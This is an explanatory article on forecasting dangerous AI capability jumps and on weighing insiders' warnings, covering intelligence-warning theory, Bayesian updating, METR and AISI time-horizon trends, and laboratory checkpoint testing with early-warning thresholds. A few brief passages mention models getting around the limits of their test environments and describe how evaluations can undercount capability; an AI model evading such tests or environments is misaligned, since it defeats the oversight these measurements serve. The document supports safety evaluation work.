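# Forecasting dangerous AI capability jumps, and whether insiders' warnings are believed

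## What a warning of a capability jump is

A capability jump is a rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is too large or too fast for the preparations people have made. The worrying cases involve dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of control, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or helping to make biological weapons. A warning of a jump is a judgement that such a threat is growing, conveyed to someone who can act on it and who understands it as a warning. Much of the vocabulary comes from intelligence services, which watched for surprise attacks during the Cold War and debated why they had missed some of them.

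### Two senses of "jump"

People use "jump" for two different events. One is a break in the trend. Researchers might track the time horizon of new models, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon has been doubling every four months and stands at two hours, and the next model reaches sixteen hours. Nobody could have predicted that by extending the trend.

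The other is a smooth trend that crosses a dangerous level before anyone has prepared. In this case the horizon keeps doubling every four months and reaches sixteen hours a year later, on schedule. Suppose that sixteen hours is roughly the work needed to break into a well-defended network, and that the defenders need two years to replace their old software. The capability then arrives a year before they are ready. This is also a jump, because here we compare the capability with the defenders' preparations rather than with last year's models.

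Many arguments confuse a break in the trend with a lack of readiness. Evidence that progress has followed a steady curve counts against a trend break, but it doesn't show that anyone is ready. When progress is steady, forecasters can extend the curve and warn early, and the hard part is getting anyone to spend money on a danger that has not arrived. A trend break leaves much less lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the event, so the people testing the new model have to detect it.

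Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump in capability to anyone who watches only whether a whole task succeeds. If an attack requires twenty steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the attack 54% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Laboratories and governments sometimes set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which they say they will take extra measures. These thresholds are much more useful if tests can detect when a model is approaching one as well as when it has crossed it.

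### Who the insiders are, and what they see

Release dates also make progress look more sudden than it is, because outsiders see the result of months of gradual improvement all at once when a company releases a model. Insiders, meaning people with direct knowledge of unreleased models, see that improvement as it happens. They include a laboratory's staff, its leaders, and outside testers with early access.

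Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column of September 2026 reported that laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data from the training of future models months in advance. Staff can test a model at intervals during training and see its scores rise before there is a product to announce. They also learn of internal incidents, such as a model getting around the limits of its test environment, that outsiders may hear about only if the company discloses them.

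Insiders are often, as Axios put it, warning about progress that the public and government cannot see. This makes their warnings valuable but hard to check. Critics tend to see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing, since the insiders' employers are spending heavily to build the same systems. Insiders also know what the model can do, but that is only half of what a claim about a jump requires. People outside the laboratory usually know better whether hospitals can patch their software in time, or how a health ministry would cope with an engineered virus.

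### Forecasts, warnings and indicators

A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as a 30% chance that by the end of next year some model will break into a particular test network without human help. Unlike a warning, a forecast doesn't need a recipient, so a forecaster can write it down, show it to nobody, and check it when the date comes.

Cynthia Grabo was a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and specialised in warning for most of that time. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) describes a warning as a belief or deduction that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. She says it is always an assessment of probabilities, and that collecting more facts does not automatically produce it. She also treats it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and the policymaker recognises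 it as a warning.

An ominous phrase deep inside a long report does not satisfy the axiom, because a busy official may have read only the first paragraph. A statement that an adversary could attack if it chose to may also fail, because it can reassure the official that the adversary has not yet decided, when the analyst believes that it probably has. Grabo notes that after a crisis, agencies search their old publications for sentences that make them look prescient, though those sentences made no impression on anyone at the time. By the same test, a laboratory that discloses a dangerous ability only on page 150 of a technical document has not given a warning.

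The axiom requires only that the official understand the message as a warning, so an official who understands it but doesn't believe it has still been warned. This may still seem to let officials off too lightly, since one who refuses to listen could never receive a warning. Grabo mostly accepts that the analyst bears the burden of getting through, and tells of a supervisor who expected policymakers to reply, after any disaster, that intelligence had not warned them often enough or loudly enough.

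Grabo also distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a development that analysts name in advance because seeing it would suggest that the threat was approaching. In her field, that meant a step an enemy should or might take before going to war. An indication is evidence that the development has occurred. For AI, an indicator might be "A model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software without help", and a test log showing a model doing so would be an indication. An indication can also be less clear, such as a fragment of information, an ambiguous report or the absence of something expected.

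Military warning indicators are an imperfect model for AI because they track the preparations of an opponent who is deciding what to do, and a model's ability to write an exploit is not a decision. AI indicators therefore have to track mostly what systems can do and how quickly they are improving. How people, or the systems themselves, will use those abilities is a separate question.

Strategic warning comes early enough to change policy or preparations, and tactical warning concerns a particular incident. Grabo concedes that strategic warning has no single accepted definition. She treats it as the earliest possible warning, sometimes months ahead, and as a judgement that an attack is probable, whether or not it is close. Tactical warning, in her strict sense, is what a front-line commander or radar operator has once the attackers are moving. Jack Davis, who wrote on the CIA's analytic methods,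 distinguishes the two more by subject than by timing. For Davis (2003), tactical warning is about when, where and how a specific attack will happen, and strategic warning is about changes in the level or character of a danger that should make officials reconsider how ready they are. "Within a year, criminals will be able to rent a model that breaks into hospital networks" is a strategic warning, while "Agents running on this model are inside this hospital's network" is a tactical one.

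Davis compares strategic warning to the position of a householder who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still fit better locks and lights. He therefore wants to judge it more by the damage it helps to avoid than by whether anyone predicted the incident. An insider looking at a half-trained model faces a dilemma of strategic warning that Davis (2002) had described in an earlier paper. Analysts who wait for evidence of an imminent attack leave no time to act, but if they predict a crisis without hard evidence, they may not be believed.

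### From signal to action

Before anyone responds to a dangerous capability, people must detect the first sign of it, interpret it and communicate it to someone with the power to act. That person must then believe the warning and decide to act. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

Any one of them can fail while the others work. Detection fails when testers never try the task at which the model has become good. Interpretation fails when a log shows a model leaving its test environment and the engineer on duty files it as a software bug. Communication fails when the engineer understands the log but a manager or a confidentiality agreement keeps the news from getting out. An official may hear the warning and take it for salesmanship, or believe it and still do nothing. Davis discusses this last case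 as an "inconvenient warning", in which officials accept at some level that the threat is real but will not accept the political and economic consequences of responding to it.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, wrote the classic study of such failures. She examined the evidence available to the United States before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to the coming event, and "noise" for the mass of evidence that points elsewhere. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), she found that the Americans had the relevant material but could not pick it out from a great deal of irrelevant material.

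In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter counts as noise the signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, even though analysts had decent grounds for taking those signs seriously. Messages that later readers found unmistakable were ambiguous in December 1941, and a few were inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. Communication failed as well as interpretation. The evidence was scattered among several government agencies. Ordinary bureaucracy delayed some of it, security rules kept other parts from people who could have used them, and nobody at the centre had put it all together.

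Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the book's foreword, was more interested in belief and decision. He blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine preoccupation with a few dangers that were familiar rather than likely. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a passage in which Schelling adds that people tend to hold back until they are certain the crisis has come, by which time it is usually too late to act.

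Pearl Harbor shows how the steps can fail, but not how often, because historians study the attacks that came as a surprise. Davis makes a similar complaint about his own profession. He says neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a record of the warnings that had worked, so the lessons come mostly from failures.

### How far a warning should move the odds

Once a warning has arrived, the recipient has to decide how much to change their mind. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic, and it is simplest in odds:

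revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the recipient gave the threat before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a laboratory's next model can break into networks unaided. A staff member at the laboratory then warns that it can. The official estimates that staff would give such a warning 60% of the time if the model had this ability and 20% of the time if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives revised odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

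The warning has more than doubled the official's estimate of the probability that the claim is true, but the claim is still three times as likely to be false as true. An official who says "probably not" after hearing an insider may therefore have taken the warning into account.

The result depends mostly on the 20% false-warning rate. If staff would warn 60% of the time whether or not the ability was real, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change, however sincere the speaker. If they would warn falsely only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 12, the odds 12 to 9, and the probability about 57%. Judging a warning therefore requires estimating how often this person would give it if it were untrue.

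If a second warning with a ratio of 3 were independent of the first, it would raise the official's odds from 3:9 to 9:9, an even chance. But warnings from five employees who have all read the same test result are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who helped test Bayes' rule on past crises, handles this problem in *A Theorem for Prediction* by treating several reports of one event as a single item. The number of reports affects only how much the analyst trusts that the event took place.

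Silence is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied Bayesian reasoning to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence had carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. Evidence also weakens with age. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, points out that a government's assurance about its policy in January is weaker evidence about its policy in February. Similarly, a reassuring test of one model is presumably weaker evidence about each successive model.

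In the CIA trial, each report received a reliability rating between 0 and 1. If a report might be pure fabrication, its likelihood ratio was raised to the power of its rating, so a ratio of 3 from a source rated 0.5 shrank to about 1.7. The rating was supposed to depend on the source's record and not on the content of the report, but Zlotnick doubted that analysts could keep the two apart. Someone who thinks a jump unlikely will tend to rate an insider who reports one as unreliable, then use that rating as a reason to go on thinking it unlikely, which counts the prior twice.

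Some experimental evidence suggests that people revise their estimates too little even when they trust the source. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave subjects a series of events and asked how much more likely each would be before a war than in peace. Zlotnick reports that when a subject's own answers implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the subject typically put the odds at about 2 to 1. When the answers implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, the subject's conclusion was nearer 6 to 1. He took this as excessive caution. The experiment shows only that the subjects' ratios and conclusions were inconsistent, and the ratios may have been too extreme.

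## Forecasting when a dangerous capability will arrive

An official who weighs an insider's warning by Bayes' rule needs prior odds to start from, and for AI those odds usually come from a forecast. Most forecasts of AI capabilities extend a trend. The forecaster picks a measure that has grown at a steady rate, estimates how long it takes to double, decides what level would be dangerous, and works out how long the remaining doublings will take:

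t = T × log₂(h/h₀)

Here h₀ is the level today, h is the dangerous level, T is the doubling time and t is the time left. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed.

Suppose the measure is the time horizon on cyber tasks. Models can now do one-hour tasks, and the forecaster thinks a model that could do eight-hour tasks would be dangerous. Getting from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which is 24 months at 8 months per doubling, or about 14 months at 4.7. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made these two estimates of the doubling time only three months apart. A defender who had planned around the slower rate would have lost ten months of lead time on switching to the faster one.

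The doubling time matters so much because it is multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. A mistake about the dangerous level has less effect, since the number of doublings grows only with the logarithm of that level. If the danger begins at 16 hours rather than eight, the forecaster has missed one doubling, which is under five months at the faster rate. But this assumes that somebody knows roughly where on the scale the danger lies. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, cautions that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how skills measured on test systems would carry over to defended ones. The eight hours in this example is a guess, and a real forecast of this kind needs a similar guess.

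### How METR and AISI measure time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and work out how long a skilled person needs for each, by timing people where they can. Then they run a model on all of them. Models tend to succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at any task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. One way to write such a curve is

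P(success) = 1 / (1 + (h/h₅₀)^b)

where h is the time a person needs for the task, h₅₀ is the horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When h equals h₅₀ the formula gives one half. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it can do any job a person could finish in two hours.

In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as at 50%, a difference of 2.3 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, someone who considers a model dangerous only when it succeeds four times in five will expect the danger about 11 months later than someone who considers a 50% success rate dangerous. The right standard depends on how much a failed attempt would hurt the attacker. With three independent attempts at even odds, an attacker succeeds at least once 87.5% of the time, but an attacker whose first failure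 would alert the defenders needs a more reliable model.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the doubling time of METR's 50% horizon at about seven months over 2019–2025. METR (2026) then enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the long-run figure was similar, at 196 days. Counting only models since 2023 gave 131 days, and counting only those since 2024 gave 89, so the choice of starting year alone can more than halve the doubling time. The choice of tasks also matters. For models since 2023, the old suite had given 165 days rather than 131, and METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR's post on the paper gives a doubling time of under three months on a separate set of real software problems.

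METR's estimates of how long each task takes a human are another source of error, because its analysis treats them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or nearly six months at the 4.7-month rate. The trend's speed therefore seems more reliable than any one model's position on it.

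AISI uses the same method for cyber security. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for instance by reverse engineering a program or attacking a web application. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' time estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it reports the 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. By this measure, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best model at each date.

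### How quickly the cyber trend broke

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered models up to October 2025, found that the cyber horizon at 50% success rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of at most about eight months, so the real pace could be faster. Its estimate was still eight months in November 2025, at both 50% and 80% success, but had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026.

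Some of that change may come from the different periods the fits cover. The February fit began in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, while the earlier chart went back to 2023. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar difference between periods in a separate study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm measured a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

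The table applies each of these doubling times to the same increase, from one hour to eight. METR's figures are for software tasks in general and the others are for cyber tasks, so the spread reflects both what each group measured and how they measured it.

| Estimate | Models counted | Doubling time | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 29 months |
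| AISI, November 2025 | earlier fit | 8 months | 24 months |
| METR, long run | since 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| METR, recent | since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |

Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either of AISI's fits implied. AISI had tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a fair test of whether a single odd result had distorted the past trend, but it could not show whether the next model would follow that trend. In May, AISI said it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and two data points were probably too few for anyone to know.

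### Where the tests run out of long tasks

AISI has difficulty estimating time horizons partly because its suite contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. To estimate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails. If it passes every task, they can't tell whether it can do tasks of up to 15 hours or up to 100 hours.

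AISI limits how many tokens the models can use because, without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The resulting trend is usable but understates what the models can do, and an attacker with money would not keep to the limit. In AISI's simulated network attacks, models had up to 100 million tokens and would probably have improved further with more.

METR ran into the same ceiling. Its January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had estimated rather than measured how long 26 of them take humans. It put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR later labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on that suite. Such wide intervals make apparent jumps hard to interpret. The next model, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours,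 which implies a doubling every two months if taken literally. But 12 hours was just inside the interval for Opus 4.5, so some of the increase could be measurement error.

METR has since tried to raise the ceiling. In November 2026 it released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

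The new suite also includes more open-ended tasks, on which the models did badly, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as code that must pass a test, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

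Ramez Naam, a critic of the fast forecasts, thinks this makes the famous charts misleading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI, and finds 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap was expected, since METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. AI also appears to manage longer tasks at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, succeeded at 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours.

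Naam's criticism applies to some dangerous capabilities more than others. Breaking into a computer is closer to the checkable kind of task, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so results on a cyber benchmark may carry over to real attacks better than results on a research benchmark carry over to real research. Running a long criminal campaign, or deciding which of several biological experiments is worth doing, requires more of the judgement that models are weak at. A forecaster who used one horizon for all of these would probably get at least one badly wrong.

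### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Before anyone measured time horizons, researchers were arguing about whether trends could predict abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper plotted scores on tasks such as arithmetic against the amount of computing used in training. Scores stayed near chance through several model sizes, then climbed steeply. GPT-3 models, for example, could barely add until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

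If this was right, a forecaster watching small models would have had no warning. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed the claim in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the suddenness came from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives credit only if every digit is right, so steady gains on each digit look like a sudden gain on the whole answer, as with the twenty-step attack described earlier.

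When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement with model size became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. They could make image models appear to have emergent abilities too by choosing a harsh enough scoring method. They did not claim that true emergence was impossible.

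"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" attributes many apparent jumps in capability to all-or-nothing scoring of gradual improvement. This result helps a forecaster who knows which smooth quantity to track and what value of it corresponds to success at the whole task. Otherwise, it mostly explains jumps after the fact. All-or-nothing scoring also matches what defenders face, since an exploit that is 90% correct usually does nothing and one that is fully correct may open the network. For them the jump is a real change in the threat, even though the underlying improvement was gradual.

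OpenAI revived the question in November 2026 by publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and proposing it as a shared measure for the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI risk writer, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity levels. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, almost three years apart. In the blogger's reading, this is because OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from training after the initial text-prediction stage, so forecasters who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of it.

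In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. They suggest that acceleration might come from AI speeding up AI research. They describe current abilities as "jagged", with systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. This unevenness may matter more for warning than the debate over emergence, because a dangerous ability can develop ahead of the others even if each ability improves smoothly.

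### How an average hides one dangerous skill

An index that averages many skills can stay on trend while one of them jumps from poor to excellent. Suppose an index averages twenty skills, each of which normally rises by 5 points from one model to the next. If nineteen rise by 2 points and one rises by 62, the index still rises by 5. Someone watching only the index would miss the jump, though the skill might be exploiting software flaws.

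Something like this may have happened with Mythos Preview. AISI calculated that the doubling time of METR's software time horizon at 80% success was 4.0 months with the model included and 4.2 months without it. Mythos Preview was close to the trend on general software tasks but far above it on AISI's narrower cyber tasks. The comparison is imperfect because METR's suite was running short of hard tasks and might not have registered a larger jump. Still, a government that relied on the general software trend would have had little reason for alarm.

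No single date for "expert-level AI" would have been right for every skill, even within biology. AISI found that models overtook people with doctorates on its open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024. By 2025, they were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, but they still could not reliably design a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. In cyber security that year, they could do about half of the tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience.

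The same unevenness appears within a single company's research. In October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A forecaster therefore needs a separate trend for each dangerous skill, and each usually has less data than the average does.

### The record of expert forecasts

Grey and Segerie (2025) list unpredictability in *The AI Risk Spectrum* among the factors that make every AI risk worse, because capabilities often arrive faster than experts expect. The best-documented forecasts mostly support their claim.

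In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks as of June 2022. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately altered pictures.

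In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise with specialists and with superforecasters, people who have an unusually accurate record of forecasting general questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in AI gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The specialists did better, but both groups had thought it very unlikely. These misses are also not independent evidence, since one period of fast progress in language models can make many forecasts wrong at once.

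For its 2025 study of biological risk, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested for it and found that OpenAI's o3 model had apparently reached it by April 2025.

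The experts said this ability would make a catastrophe five times as likely, and they predicted it was years away when it probably already existed. Correcting this required running the test rather than extending trends more skillfully, because the mistake was about what AI could already do.

Even people who follow the measurements closely have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster says they predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within months of the forecast's starting point, which made the forecast look too low. If METR's latest figure of about a working week holds up, the outcome will be near the 80th percentile, a modest miss. However, METR obtained that figure on a different set of tasks.

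### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he acknowledged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

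*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted even faster growth. Part of its forecast was superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10% less, three doublings take 12.7 months, compared with 14.1 under ordinary exponential growth. The difference is small at first but grows as the doublings get shorter, and in theory infinitely many would fit into 47 months.

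AI progress soon seemed to be falling behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. In a forum thread by tdo, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, and that the best model had 75%. Another pointed out that the superexponential curve required an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had 25 minutes, and the commenter could not see how any model would come close.

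None did that year. But in the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was wrong by a few months. Naam complains that the scenario overestimates the length of real-world tasks by more than a hundredfold. Both can be right, because one concerns a benchmark and the other concerns daily work in a laboratory. Forecasters who don't say in advance which they mean can easily claim success afterwards.

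Among the notable benchmark forecasts, those that were too early missed by months, while some that were too late missed by years. That might be a reason to give forecasts of early arrival more credit than they usually get. But people remember the striking cases, and nobody has a complete list. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to check how well calibrated anyone is.

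### Whether insiders forecast better

Laboratory staff's public predictions are not clearly more accurate than outsiders', even though staff see unreleased models. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September that had not happened across the software industry, and people disagreed about how close Anthropic had come. *AI 2027*, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, predicted faster progress than occurred on the measures above. RAND's Sarma and colleagues also observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This suggests that inside information does not settle the question.

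A better case for insiders comes from Anthropic in 2026. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. On Anthropic's capability index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the previous one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Many outsiders had not expected this. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who had been too optimistic about speed in 2025, had this time expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research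 than he had realised.

Insiders had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, and they could see it first partly because they had access to unreleased models. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. The outsiders may have been reasoning well from data that was several months old.

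But the same episode shows how unreliable insiders' impressions can be. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because one person's speed at a task doesn't measure the company's rate of progress. Anthropic's formal estimates were much closer to METR's. One of its technical reports had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher mainly because it included the newer models.

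Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion either. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cause of the speed-up matters for forecasts because a trend driven by AI's own contribution could keep accelerating. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that increased spending and other inputs may explain much of it.

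On this evidence, insiders know more than outsiders about what models can do now, and perhaps about what they will do in the next few months. Nobody has shown that insiders are better at predicting when later capabilities will arrive. An official who hears from an insider should probably ask first for measurements of the newest models, and give a predicted date two years away about as much weight as one from anyone else.

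## Detecting a jump inside the laboratory

A laboratory starts measuring a new model long before release. It usually trains several small models first, using the recipe planned for the large one, and extrapolates from their scores to predict the large model's performance. As the large model trains, staff save copies of it, called checkpoints, and test some of them. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can on dangerous tasks, compare the result with a capability threshold, and decide which precautions the model needs.

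The predictions from small models have the same weaknesses as any other trend fit, but they are useful for spotting surprises because the laboratory soon finds out whether they were right. If a checkpoint halfway through training already beats the score predicted for the finished model, staff have good reason to run the dangerous-capability tests earlier than planned.

Those tests can take experts days to run and judge, so running all of them on every checkpoint is impractical. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, set out a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment and then a decision about capability. A quick first check lets a laboratory reserve the slower tests for models that might be near a threshold. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, which reached version 3.2 in April 2026.

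### Why the alarm sits below the danger level

An early-warning test has to go off before the model is dangerous, because safeguards take time to build and the model keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose an ability doubles every T months, staff test for it every g months, and new safeguards take r months. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level the day after a test. Staff find out g months later and finish the safeguards r months after that, by which time the ability has doubled (g + r)/T times. The highest safe setting for the alarm is therefore

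warning level = dangerous level / 2^((g + r)/T)

If models become dangerous once they can complete eight-hour cyber tasks, and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, the alarm should be set at four hours. That leaves four months before the danger point, enough to cover a one-month gap between tests and the three months needed to build safeguards. If the doubling time falls to two months, the alarm should be set at two hours. Testing weekly instead of monthly would then raise the threshold only to about 2.6 hours, because most of the delay comes from building the safeguards.

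The formula assumes that the test is accurate and the trend is steady. If the test measures a model's horizon at half its true length, the margin shrinks by one doubling. A break in the trend can eliminate the margin entirely. If a model goes from two hours to sixteen between checkpoints, it has jumped three doublings, and the four-hour alarm would go off only after the model had become dangerous. Faster progress also shortens the warning time. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated, a margin that used to give four months of warning now gives about two.

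An early version of Anthropic's policy aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better methods. If staff test after every fourfold increase, that leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else. The company also used easier tasks as an early warning. One of its warning thresholds for autonomy was 50% success on a suite of five tasks.

A very low warning level sets off alarms for models that are nowhere near dangerous, and staff who have delayed their work for several false alarms may start to dispute the next one.

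### Signals from within training

Testing checkpoints shows what a model can already do. Some researchers hope to predict an ability by looking inside the model for a component that forms before it. Howe (2026) tried this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Earlier research had shown that a component that looks back at the previous word tends to form before induction does.

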